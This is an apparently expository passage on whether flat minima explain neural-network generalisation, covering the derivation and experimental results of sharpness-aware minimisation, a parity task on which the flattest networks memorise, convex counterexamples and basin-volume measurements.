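Narrower versions of the same idea fit the evidence better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) treats a solution's sharpness as partly reflecting how complex a function the task requires. Networks trained with standard techniques for limiting overfitting, such as weight decay, often ended at sharper minima and could still generalise better. Chen et al. (2026), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, argue that sharpness measures how far a network compresses its internal representation of the inputs. Compression may help prediction on one task and harm it on another, which would account for some of the contradictory correlations between sharpness and generalisation.

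## Sharpness-aware minimisation on image classifiers

The comparisons so far involve networks that happened to end up flat or sharp. Deliberately lowering sharpness tests the flatness claim more directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) made this practical for large networks with SAM, the method they introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. SAM lowered the test error of nearly every image classifier they tried.

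### Deriving the update

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low training loss L(w). SAM looks for weights surrounded by low loss, by trying to solve

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) ].

The inner maximum equals the loss L(w) plus the worst-case sharpness at radius ρ, so the objective penalises both. Foret and colleagues add ordinary weight decay and choose ρ by trial; 0.05 is a good default.

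Finding the exact worst change δ would be a large optimisation problem at every training step, so they approximate it. For small δ, L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + δᵀg, where g is the gradient at w. Among all changes of length at most ρ, the one that makes δᵀg largest points along the gradient:

δ̂ = ρg / ‖g‖.

The next task is to lower L(w + δ̂) by changing w. The exact gradient of this quantity has two parts: the ordinary gradient evaluated at w + δ̂, and a correction because δ̂ itself depends on w. The correction involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop it to save computation, and in a trial on one network this also gave a lower test error, for reasons they could not identify. The update is then

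w ← w − η∇L(w + δ̂).

Each step of sharpness-aware minimisation computes the gradient at the current weights, moves a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes a second gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights. A step therefore takes about twice as much computation as one that uses a single gradient.

This update depends on curvature even though SAM never computes the Hessian H. To first order in ρ, the second gradient is g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is also the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖g‖, as Singh, Mobahi and colleagues point out in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025). SAM therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the norm of the gradient, and the added term ρHg/‖g‖ is largest when g points in a direction of high curvature.

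### One step on the two-weight network

The two-weight network from the rescaling argument has loss ½(uv − 1)². It fits the data exactly wherever uv = 1, and the flattest point on that curve is (1, 1). At the starting point (u, v) = (2, 0.6), the output is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. The plain gradient there is 0.2 × (v, u) = (0.12, 0.40).

SAM with ρ = 0.1 first moves a distance of 0.1 in this direction, to about (2.029, 0.696), where the output is 1.412. The gradient there is 0.412 × (0.696, 2.029), or about (0.286, 0.835). From the starting point, with a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent goes to (1.988, 0.560) and SAM goes to about (1.971, 0.517).

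The imbalance u² − v² is zero at the flattest fit, (1, 1), so it measures how far the weights are from that fit. It falls from 3.640 to 3.639 under plain descent and to about 3.62 under SAM. SAM's gradient is about twice as long as the plain one, but this explains only about a quarter of the difference, because a plain step of the same length would reduce the imbalance only to 3.633.

The two methods differ more once the weights are close to the curve. Plain descent slows to a halt there because the gradient vanishes. SAM still moves a full distance ρ uphill before it computes its second gradient, so that gradient does not vanish. Each step then reduces the imbalance by a fraction of roughly 2ηρ², or 0.2% here. Over several hundred steps, the weights drift along the curve towards (1, 1) while crossing back and forth over it.

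The hopping also means SAM may never settle. Oikonomou and Loizou (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analysed a class of loss functions on which ordinary gradient descent converges. They could guarantee only that full-batch SAM with fixed ρ and step size reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum. A version that leaves out the division by ‖g‖ converges to the minimum itself, and so does SAM if ρ and the step size shrink during training.

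### The PAC-Bayes bound

Foret and colleagues justified the objective with a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the bound is a ceiling on the loss on new examples, and it holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. It applies to networks drawn at random from a distribution over weights. The researcher fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data, and chooses another, the posterior, afterwards. For networks drawn from the posterior, the average loss on new data is at most the average training loss plus

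√[ (KL + log(n/p)) / (2(n − 1)) ],

where n is the number of training examples and p is the probability that the bound fails. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

For SAM, the prior is a Gaussian distribution over weights centred on zero, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. At a flat minimum, the posterior can be wide without raising the average training loss, and a wider posterior has a smaller KL divergence from the prior. Large weights increase the KL divergence because they move the posterior's centre further from zero. The reasoning resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument, because KL divergence measures how much information it takes to specify the posterior given the prior.

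Two more steps lead from clouds to a single network. Foret and colleagues replace the average training loss under noise with the worst loss within distance ρ, and they assume that adding noise to the final weights would not reduce the loss on new data. The result is

loss on new data ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

where h is an increasing function. A larger ρ lowers the second term but raises the first, and the first rises least at a flat minimum.

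The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee for networks of ordinary size. If the loss is an error rate, it cannot exceed 1, but the proof shows that the bound does once ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1), where n is the number of training images and k is the number of weights. With 50,000 images, 1.65 million weights and ρ = 0.05, the bound passes 1 when the weight vector's length reaches 0.018, which is far shorter than in any normally trained network. The bound can still guide the choice of what to minimise, but it does not explain SAM's low error rates.

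Like the standard theory, the bound assumes that training and new examples come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) extends the argument to a sequence of shifting domains, but the extended bound needs an extra term for how far the best weights move from one domain to the next, which flatness on the training data does not determine.

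### Error rates on CIFAR and ImageNet

Foret and colleagues trained existing image classifiers with SAM instead of the usual procedure and kept most other settings the same. Because SAM requires more computation, on CIFAR they let the standard runs train for up to twice as many epochs and reported the better result. The table gives mean test error over five runs. "Basic" augmentation means flips and crops, AutoAugment is a stronger set of image changes, and ShakeDrop limits overfitting by randomly disturbing parts of the network.

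| Network and training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic, 200 epochs | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 epochs | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet, ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 1.6% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

SAM reduced error in every row, but much less in the last one, where training already included two strong methods for preventing overfitting. On CIFAR-100, it cut the PyramidNet's error by 5.1 percentage points with basic augmentation, but by only 0.3 with the full set of methods. SAM and the other methods evidently remove some of the same errors.

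On ImageNet, the researchers trained ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They reported results after 100, 200 and 400 epochs, so readers can compare sharpness-aware minimisation with standard training at roughly equal computation by giving standard training twice as many epochs.

| Network | Standard, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Standard, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
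|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

With equal compute, SAM does better than standard training in every comparison except the one with the least compute. The larger networks overfitted when standard training was extended from 200 to 400 epochs. With SAM, the error of all three networks kept falling, to 20.9%, 19.0% and 18.4%. Gains were smaller when the researchers fine-tuned large classifiers that others had trained on huge image collections. For the largest of these, EfficientNet-L2, SAM reduced ImageNet error from 11.8% to 11.39%.

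### Wrong labels

SAM made the biggest difference when many of the training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and tested a small ResNet on images with correct labels. With 40% of the labels changed, test accuracy was 68.8% under SGD and 93.4% under SAM. With 80% changed, it was 26.2% under SGD and 77.9% under SAM. MentorMix, a more complex method designed for wrong labels, reached 94.2% with 40% changed and 81.0% with 80% changed.

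These results depended on a good choice of ρ. In a two-stage version of the method, with 80% of the labels changed, validation error was 21.0% at ρ = 0.05 but 73.1% at 0.02 and 56.1% at 0.1. The researchers chose ρ using validation images with correct labels, which someone with an unreliable dataset might not have.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Baek and colleagues that links SAM's resistance to wrong labels with its effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs. SAM could therefore limit memorisation by changing how the outputs respond during training, regardless of how flat the final minimum is.

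### Small groups of examples

The bound concerns the worst perturbation for the whole training set, but SAM computes a separate perturbation for each batch. When Foret and colleagues split a batch across several processors, each processor computed a perturbation from its own share of the examples. They found that test error was generally lower when fewer examples shared a perturbation. Sharpness measured on small groups of examples was also a better predictor of the generalisation gap than sharpness measured on the full training set.

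In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) compared ways of changing the weights during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random changes gave a marginal improvement over ordinary training, and worst-case changes computed on the whole training set did not help substantially either. Only worst-case changes computed on groups of 128 examples gave a substantial gain.

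The proof used to justify sharpness-aware minimisation starts from random noise, and each later replacement loosens the bound. The bound is therefore tightest for random noise and loosest for small groups, which is a problem for the justification because only the method using small groups succeeded.

In its penalty form, SAM with small groups penalises sensitivity that cancels out in a large group. Suppose two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 with respect to the same weight. Their average gradient is zero, so a slope penalty on the pair is also zero. If SAM treats them separately, each slope is 1 and the average penalty is ρ. Group size also changes which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. In the theory of Wen, Ma and Li, SAM with one example per batch favours a small trace, and full-batch SAM favours a small λmax.

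Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two more mundane explanations for the benefit of small groups. The first was that a single uphill step finds the worst perturbation more accurately for a small group. It does, but taking ten uphill steps did not noticeably improve test error. The second was that small groups change the effect of batch normalisation, but the benefit remained in networks whose normalisation does not depend on the batch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest instead that small groups alter which of the many exact fits training selects, and they proved this for a simple class of linear networks.

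### More faithful and cheaper versions

If SAM works because it minimises the worst loss nearby, a closer approximation of that loss might improve its results. In an early experiment on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues took five uphill steps instead of one. Their estimate of sharpness rose from 0.17 to 2.26, so one step had missed most of it, but the test error was 2.77% in both cases.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trace the difficulty to the last part of the update, which applies the gradient computed after an uphill step to the original weights. Moving against that gradient need not reduce the worst loss near the original weights. They argue that it usually helps because that gradient points closer to the highest nearby loss than the gradient at the original weights does. After several uphill steps, the weights may have strayed too far from that direction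 for the final gradient to indicate it well.

Chen and Zhou's method, XSAM, searches explicitly for the high point. It measures the loss in 20 to 40 directions within the plane containing the uphill displacement and the gradient at its end, then moves the weights away from the direction with the highest loss. This direction changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough, and training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours, compared with 2.40 for SAM. Accuracy was 78.55% with SGD, 80.93% with SAM and 81.24% with XSAM. On ImageNet, XSAM raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.04% to 77.22%. Chen and Zhou also found flatter minima with XSAM, which fits the flatness explanation, but following the objective more closely improved accuracy far less than switching from SGD to SAM did.

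Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation SAM requires. *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that alternate SAM steps with ordinary ones, perturb only some of the weights, or use only some of the examples. Another method, LookSAM, computes the full SAM update periodically and reuses part of it in the steps between.

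Tan and colleagues studied calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns 80% probability to each of 100 predictions, about 80 of them should be correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet, SAM reduced this error from 3.39% to 1.52% for a ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the architecture behind language models, the error fell from 9.72% to 1.76%, and accuracy rose from 71.35% to 75.42%.

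Their explanation is that moving the weights uphill lowers the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training with these shifted weights discourages extreme confidence, much as an explicit penalty on confident predictions would. They strengthened the effect in a variant called CSAM, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. CSAM reduced the two calibration errors further, to 1.18% and 1.58%, and slightly raised accuracy.

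### Language models

SAM has been less successful in pretraining language models, where a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Singh and colleagues compared it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for these models. In a model with 23.9 million weights, the loss on held-out text was 3.71 with SAM and 3.69 with AdamW, even though SAM used twice as much computation per step. SAM was also slightly worse at the next two model sizes, and at 1.2 billion weights it failed numerically unless they increased ρ gradually.

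Yet SAM did find flatter solutions. The smallest of these models predicted worse with SAM than with AdamW, even though its λmax was 2.71 with SAM and 10.61 with AdamW, and its trace was about 3,325 compared with 4,898.

Singh and colleagues explain this by splitting the curvature of the loss into two parts. One comes from how the loss depends on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the other from how the logits curve as the weights change. In image classifiers, both parts contributed comparably to SAM's sharpness penalty for most of training, but in language models the first part dominated. A model can reduce the first part just by becoming more confident, without learning anything useful. With two possible answers, the curvature with respect to the difference in logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5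 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the favoured answer is right.

They therefore designed Functional-SAM, which applies the perturbation only where the update depends on the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Functional-SAM, combined with a rescaling of the perturbation to match AdamW, reduced the loss of the 23.9-million-weight model to 3.63, and that of a 1.2-billion-weight model from 2.63 to 2.61. This combination gave the smaller model a λmax of 6.20, more than twice SAM's, but the lowest trace of all the methods. The result supports a narrower version of the flatness claim, in which the source of the curvature matters as well as the amount.

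A flat minimum can also be useful after pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found that SAM gave similar or worse pretraining loss but made models forget less during later fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model on computer code, its loss on text like its pretraining data rose by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW. They also trained an existing one-billion-weight model further with SAM. Compared with a model given the same extra training with AdamW, it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and lost 40% less performance when its weights were stored in four bits each. Using SAM only late in training avoids most of its extra computation.

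Flatness has a more direct role in these results than in ordinary generalisation, because fine-tuning and rounding change the weights, while testing a classifier on new images does not. The curvature in the direction of that change affects how much the loss rises.

### Whether flatness causes the gain

On image classifiers, SAM often lowers both curvature and test error. In one WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured a λmax of about 24 after standard training and 1.0 after SAM. But SAM changes every training step, which also changes the path of the weights, the network's confidence and its response to wrong labels. Any of these changes could improve accuracy and make the network flatter as a side effect. Attributing the gain to flatness would require changing the flatness while holding the rest fixed, or reaching the same flatness by another method and getting the same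 gain.

Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SAM and with SGD, without data augmentation. Late in training, validation accuracy averaged 80.5% with SAM and 76.7% with SGD. When they replaced SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length, accuracy averaged 76.5%, so the benefit depends on the step's direction. A random step usually raises the loss much less than an uphill step of the same length, so this result does not count against the flatness explanation.

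Penalising λmax or the trace directly generally improved accuracy over SGD but left it well below SAM's. The penalties applied only to the final classifying layer, so this is weaker evidence against the flatness explanation than if they had covered the whole network. In another comparison, larger random weight noise brought validation accuracy to 80.1%, close to SAM's, but training accuracy fell to 95.7%. SAM fitted almost every training image, so the two methods reached similar validation accuracy in different ways.

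Comparisons between fully trained networks provide clearer counterexamples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks to zero training error with SAM and with ordinary SGD, using batches of 128 and 1,024. At each batch size, the SAM network was flatter and more accurate than the SGD network. However, the large-batch SAM network was flatter than the small-batch SGD network but had a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100). They measured sharpness on groups of 128 examples, the version of the measure most favourable to SAM, and it did not rank all the networks in order of test error at any radius they tried.

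In the experiments of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, SAM often increased several measures of sharpness, including the worst-case sharpness it is supposed to minimise.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that similar failures are possible even for convex losses, whose surfaces have no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. On some convex problems, gradient descent on the sharpness-aware objective reaches a flat minimum that predicts new data worse than the solution found by plain gradient descent. SAM itself can reach a minimum that is not flat and also predicts worse. These are constructed cases, and SAM's record on image classifiers shows that they are not typical there. But they show that SAM's objective does not guarantee that training will reach a flat minimum, and that flatness does not guarantee better prediction.

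## A parity task on which the flattest networks can fail

The objection from rescaled weights did not refute the weak form of the flatness claim, because rescaling cannot turn a bad network into the flattest one. Wen and colleagues tested that form on a task simple enough that they could calculate the lowest possible sharpness by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct label is the product of the first two numbers, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. This is the parity, or XOR, of two bits, and the other d − 2 numbers do not affect it. In the main experiments d was 30, and the network trained on 100 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs.

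The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. A unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a adds a × max(0, w·x + b) to the output, so the bias sets how large w·x must be for the unit to become active. The loss is the squared error, and the sharpness measure is the trace of its Hessian. A flattest exact fit is a setting of the weights with the lowest trace among those with zero training loss.

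### How a bias lets a flat network memorise

At an exact fit, the trace is twice the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. Suppose that only one unit is active on some example, and that its activity (before the outgoing weight) is h. The derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is h, and the derivatives with respect to its incoming weights and bias are ±a. There are d + 1 of these, so the squared length of the gradient is

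h² + (d + 1)a².

The output ah must equal the label, 1 or −1, so a² = 1/h². The sum is then lowest when h² = √(d + 1), where it equals 2√(d + 1). Using several active units cannot reduce it, because a unit that contributes p to the output adds at least 2√(d + 1) × |p| to the sum, and the contributions must add up to 1 or −1. If some contributions cancel, the sum is higher. Any exact fit therefore has a trace of at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30.

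A network that has learned the rule can reach this minimum with four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. The unit for (1, 1), for example, computes r × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where r² = √(d + 1). It outputs r if both numbers are 1 and zero otherwise. Exactly one of the four units is active on any input, and its outgoing weight, 1/r or −1/r, turns its output into the right label.

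A network that has only memorised its training set can reach the same minimum with one unit per example. For a training input x₁ in 30 dimensions, the product x₁·x is 30 if x is the same corner of the cube and at most 28 if x is any other corner. A unit that computes r × max(0, x₁·x − 29) is therefore active only on that corner. Each training example again has one active unit with activity r, so the trace is again 22.3. The network outputs zero on every input outside the training set. Wen and colleagues count a zero output as a mistake, which gives an error rate of 1 − n/2^d for n training examples. Guessing a label whenever the output is zero would reduce the error rate to about one half, which is no better than chance.

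One can move gradually from one network to the other without changing the sharpness. If the four units supply a share λ of each training output and the memorising units supply the rest, the blend still fits the training data exactly and still has the minimum trace. On unseen inputs, it outputs λ times the correct label. Minimising the trace therefore does not favour any value of λ over another.

The memorising construction also works beyond cubes, whenever each training input is a corner of the training set's convex hull, because a threshold can then separate any one input from all the others. Wen and colleagues proved that deeper fully connected networks also have flattest solutions that memorise, provided that the first layer has biases and each hidden layer has one unit per example.

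### Why removing the bias helps

A network can solve the parity task without biases, since x₁x₂ = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|) and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. Without a bias, a unit that is active on a corner x is inactive on the opposite corner −x. Each unit is active on about half of all inputs, so with enough training examples it can no longer be active on just one of them.

Wen and colleagues used this to prove that every flattest exact fit generalises if the network has no biases and the number of training examples, n, is at least of order d log d. Their proof bounds the path norm, which here is the sum over units of |a| times the length of w. Without biases, every unit is active on a substantial share of the examples, so each one raises the trace in proportion to its term in the path norm. The four-unit solution has a small path norm, so any solution at least as flat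 must have a small one too. Networks with a small path norm form a limited enough set of functions for classical learning theory to bound the test loss at order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods based on the neural tangent kernel, which in effect keep the network's features fixed, need on the order of d² examples for this task.

In a network with biases, a unit that is active on only one of n examples adds 1/n of its size to the average. For d = 30 and n = 100, the memorising network has a path norm of about 548, not counting biases, compared with 5.7 for the four-unit network with biases. The two networks still have the same trace.

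The two networks also differ in the total size of their weights. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, analysed the same two constructions and proved that the generalising one has the smaller weight norm once there are enough training examples. By Harwani's formulas, the squared norm of the full weight vector in the example above is about 68 for the four-unit network and 485,000 for the memorising one. Weight decay can therefore favour the network that has learned the rule, even though a penalty on the trace cannot.

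### What SAM found

Wen and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units using SAM, with one example per batch because that version favours a small trace in theory. They also tried two simplified forms of normalisation. One resembles batch normalisation and divides each unit's output by its typical size over the training set. The other resembles layer normalisation and divides the hidden layer's outputs for each example by their combined length.

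| Two-layer network | Do all flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases, simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for certain training sets | Yes |
| Biases, simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network without biases, both SAM and gradient descent with weight decay reached perfect test accuracy. With biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent but predicted much worse, and its test accuracy began to fall after 4,000 epochs. SAM came close to the lowest possible trace wherever Wen and colleagues could calculate it, so its worse predictions were not due to a failure to minimise sharpness.

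The comparison with gradient descent is harder to interpret, because those runs used weight decay and the SAM runs did not, and Harwani's analysis implies that weight decay should help here. The experiment shows that reaching a very flat minimum is not enough to ensure good predictions, but it does not show that SAM's uphill step made the predictions worse than plain training would have.

SAM also generalised poorly in a three-layer network with biases and in a two-layer network with a smooth substitute for ReLU, for which no one had proved that flat memorising solutions exist. The network without biases again predicted much better than the one with biases on points drawn from a ten-dimensional ball, where the correct output was |x₁| − |x₂|.

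The results also held for logistic loss with label smoothing, which sets the training targets slightly below complete certainty. Without smoothing, there may be no flattest solution, because larger outputs reduce both the loss and its curvature. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that arbitrarily flat exact fits exist for a single input variable, although gradient descent did not converge to them in experiments.

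With simplified batch normalisation, SAM found an easily interpreted solution in which the four largest hidden units responded almost entirely to the first two numbers. In the largest unit, the weights on these numbers were 18.581 and −18.582, while the other 28 weights had a combined length of 0.02. The theorem for this network assumes that each combination of the irrelevant numbers in the training set appears with all four settings of the first two, but SAM generalised without that condition.

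The network with simplified layer normalisation is the hardest case for the flatness explanation. Some of its flattest solutions memorise and others generalise, as in the plain network with biases, yet SAM reached almost perfect test accuracy. It did so even when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights, so that SAM could not reduce sharpness simply by making them larger. Low sharpness cannot explain this result, because equally flat solutions that memorise were also available. Something else about the training process must have led SAM to a solution that generalises, and Wen and colleagues did not identify it.

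### Flat minima of convex problems

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (ICML 2026) proves its results for stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights. It counts a minimum as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it, which is much stricter than requiring a small trace.

The main construction has 2ⁿ + 1 weights for n training examples. Each example is a random string of zeros and ones that determines which of the first 2ⁿ weights count for it, and the last weight always counts. The loss on an example is

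½ × max(0, s − ρ)²,

where s is the length of the vector of weights that count. The chance that a particular weight counts for none of the training examples is only 2⁻ⁿ, but there are 2ⁿ such weights, so at least one of them does so with a probability of about 63%. Setting that weight to 1 and the others to zero gives zero training loss, and the loss remains zero after any further change of length up to ρ. However, the same weight counts for half of all new examples. The average test loss is therefore (1 − ρ)²/4, however large n is.

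The same problem has a sharp minimum that predicts perfectly. If the last weight is ρ and the rest are zero, the loss is zero on every possible example, but raising the last weight by δ increases the training loss by ½δ². This point is sharp only because it lies on the edge of a flat region. The centre of that region, where all the weights are zero, is a flat minimum that also predicts perfectly. The construction therefore proves that a flat minimum can be bad, but not that flat minima are generally worse than sharp ones.

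The same work also calculates how high the test loss can be for algorithms that look for flat minima. One such algorithm, sharpness-aware gradient descent, finds the exact point of highest training loss within a radius r of the current weights and uses the gradient there. For a suitable radius, it provably converges to a flat minimum. On a constructed problem, however, its test loss is at least of order η²(r − ρ)²T after T steps of size η. That problem contains T separate copies of the bad direction, and each step moves the weights about η(r − ρ) in a new copy. The moves are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. With a large step size and a radius exceeding ρ by about 1/√T, the test loss does not shrink as the number of training examples n grows, whereas that of plain gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/n.

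For SAM itself, the lower bound is of order η²r²T and is proved only for ρ = 0. The work also gives upper bounds on the test loss, of order 1/n + r²n for n steps of suitable size and a radius close enough to ρ. A radius of at most 1/n therefore keeps the bound at order 1/n, as for plain gradient descent.

These problems are very unlike deep learning. They have no hidden units or learned features, and their losses were designed to produce the failure. For 100 training examples, the main construction needs about 10³⁰ weights, far more than any real network has. The lower bounds also depend on particular step sizes and, for sharpness-aware gradient descent, on a search radius larger than the flat region. In their plain-language summary of *Flat Minima and Generalization*, the researchers write that their findings "do not mean that flatness is useless".

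The construction still helps explain why flatness can mislead. The training loss can be flat in some direction because the network's predictions are robust, or because the training examples hardly depend on it. The bad weight in the convex problem is an extreme case of the second kind, since no training example depends on it, and the memorising units in the parity network are a milder case, since only one example depends on each.

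### When the flattest solutions do generalise

Vardhan and colleagues give conditions under which such solutions are not among the flattest. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on a few input directions, and networks without biases. For ReLU units, they show that rescaling can reduce the trace to a minimum of about √d times the path norm, much as in the parity proof. If the hidden units respond to the wrong directions, the labels are almost like random noise relative to the units' outputs. Fitting the labels then requires larger outgoing weights, which raise the path norm and the trace.

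The guarantee for the flattest solutions requires labels that are a sum of functions, each depending on one direction. The standard deviation of the label noise must be smaller than about 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units and n the number of examples. For 1,000 examples and 2,000 units, that is about 0.0007, while the labels are of order 1. A small network of the same type must also be able to approximate the true function about as closely.

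For ReLU networks, the minimum trace is of order √d, but some solutions that generalise poorly have a trace of order √(dn). Any generalisation bound that covers every exact fit up to that level is therefore vacuous. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that level is √n times the minimum, or about 100 times with 10,000 examples. For units that square their input, the ratio is n^(2/3).

Vardhan and colleagues tested the theory by fixing random incoming weights and computing the outgoing weights that gave the flattest exact fit, instead of training the networks in the usual way. When the labels were a sum of five functions, each depending on one input direction, flatter solutions had lower test loss for every type of unit they tried. When the labels depended on a single direction, this pattern did not hold for ReLU networks, which the researchers attribute to hidden units that responded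 too similarly. It also did not hold when the labels depended on 50 of the 100 input directions, and the network could not approximate that function well.

The guarantee given by Vardhan and colleagues depends on the network having no biases and on an assumption that the hidden units respond in varied ways to typical inputs, which units that are almost never active would violate. They attribute the conflict with the parity result to the data, saying that Gaussian inputs are unlikely all to be corners of their convex hull. But their theory uses as many examples as dimensions, and d Gaussian points in d dimensions are all corners of their hull with probability 1, so a network with biases could memorise Gaussian inputs at minimum trace too. They also say that their results extend to networks with biases, but this can be true only under a similar assumption about the hidden units.

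They also acknowledge that each guarantee holds with high probability for a single model, not for all the flattest solutions at once. Training sets the weights using the data, so it might produce one of the exceptions.

### The shape of the data

In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied the data. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with biases and measured sharpness by λmax. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where λmax is at most about 2/η, and they asked whether all solutions within this limit generalise.

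If the inputs lie on a sphere, staying within the limit does not guarantee generalisation. Each point on a sphere is a corner of the hull, so a unit can respond to a small cap containing one training example, and some networks within the limit fit the training labels exactly. If the inputs lie instead in a mixture of low-dimensional balls, every solution within the limit has a generalisation gap of at most order n^(−1/(2k+4)), where k is the dimension of the balls. This guarantee is weak in practice, because even for k = 2, halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples. But it does not worsen with the number of raw input dimensions. It applies because a unit whose threshold passes through the middle of the data must respond to many examples. Guarantees for curve fitting with one input variable rely on a similar effect.

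Whether a low trace or a low λmax is enough for good prediction depends on the network and the data. On the parity task, the weak form of the flatness claim is true of two-layer networks without biases but false once the units have biases. Taken literally, it is probably also false for wide fully connected networks on ordinary images. Balestriero and colleagues found that new images rarely fall inside the hull of the training images in raw pixel space, so most training images should be corners of their own hull. This is the condition under which one of the flattest solutions memorises the training data. For such networks, the claim can hold only for the flat solutions that training reaches.

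## Basin volume, training-set size and delayed generalisation

If some flat minima predict badly, flatness alone does not explain why training ends at the ones that predict well. According to the volume hypothesis, the probability that training ends in a minimum is roughly proportional to its basin volume, the size of the connected region of weights around it in which the training loss stays low. Unlike the gradient-noise account of large-batch training, this explanation does not depend on the details of the optimiser, so any method that starts from random weights and lowers the loss should mostly end in large basins.

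In many dimensions, small differences in width produce very large differences in volume. If one basin is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is 1.1^1,000, or about 10^41, times as large. Training would then almost never end in the narrower basin, even if the two looked nearly the same in a plot. The hypothesis does not settle whether the solutions with the most volume also predict well.

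### Minima trained to fail

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, tested this by producing bad minima on purpose. They trained a network to classify the training examples correctly and to misclassify a second, "poison" set from the same distribution. Their loss was

(1 − β) × mean of −log p over the training set + β × mean of −log(1 − p) over the poison set,

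where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and β is the share of poison examples in each batch. A network with enough weights can bring both terms close to zero.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2% respectively. On a toy problem with two classes of points in a spiral, Huang and colleagues found bad minima close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary SGD. These minima had test accuracies below 53%, barely better than chance, while SGD ended at 98.5%. Distance from the usual path therefore does not explain why training avoids bad minima.

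To measure a basin, they moved the weights in a random direction until the loss reached 0.1 and recorded the distance r. The volume of a basin in n dimensions is the average of rⁿ over all directions, multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1. Using 3,000 random directions per minimum, they found that volume fell as test accuracy fell. On SVHN, the good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size they give for a ResNet-18, a basin only 9% wider in every direction would have a volume that much larger.

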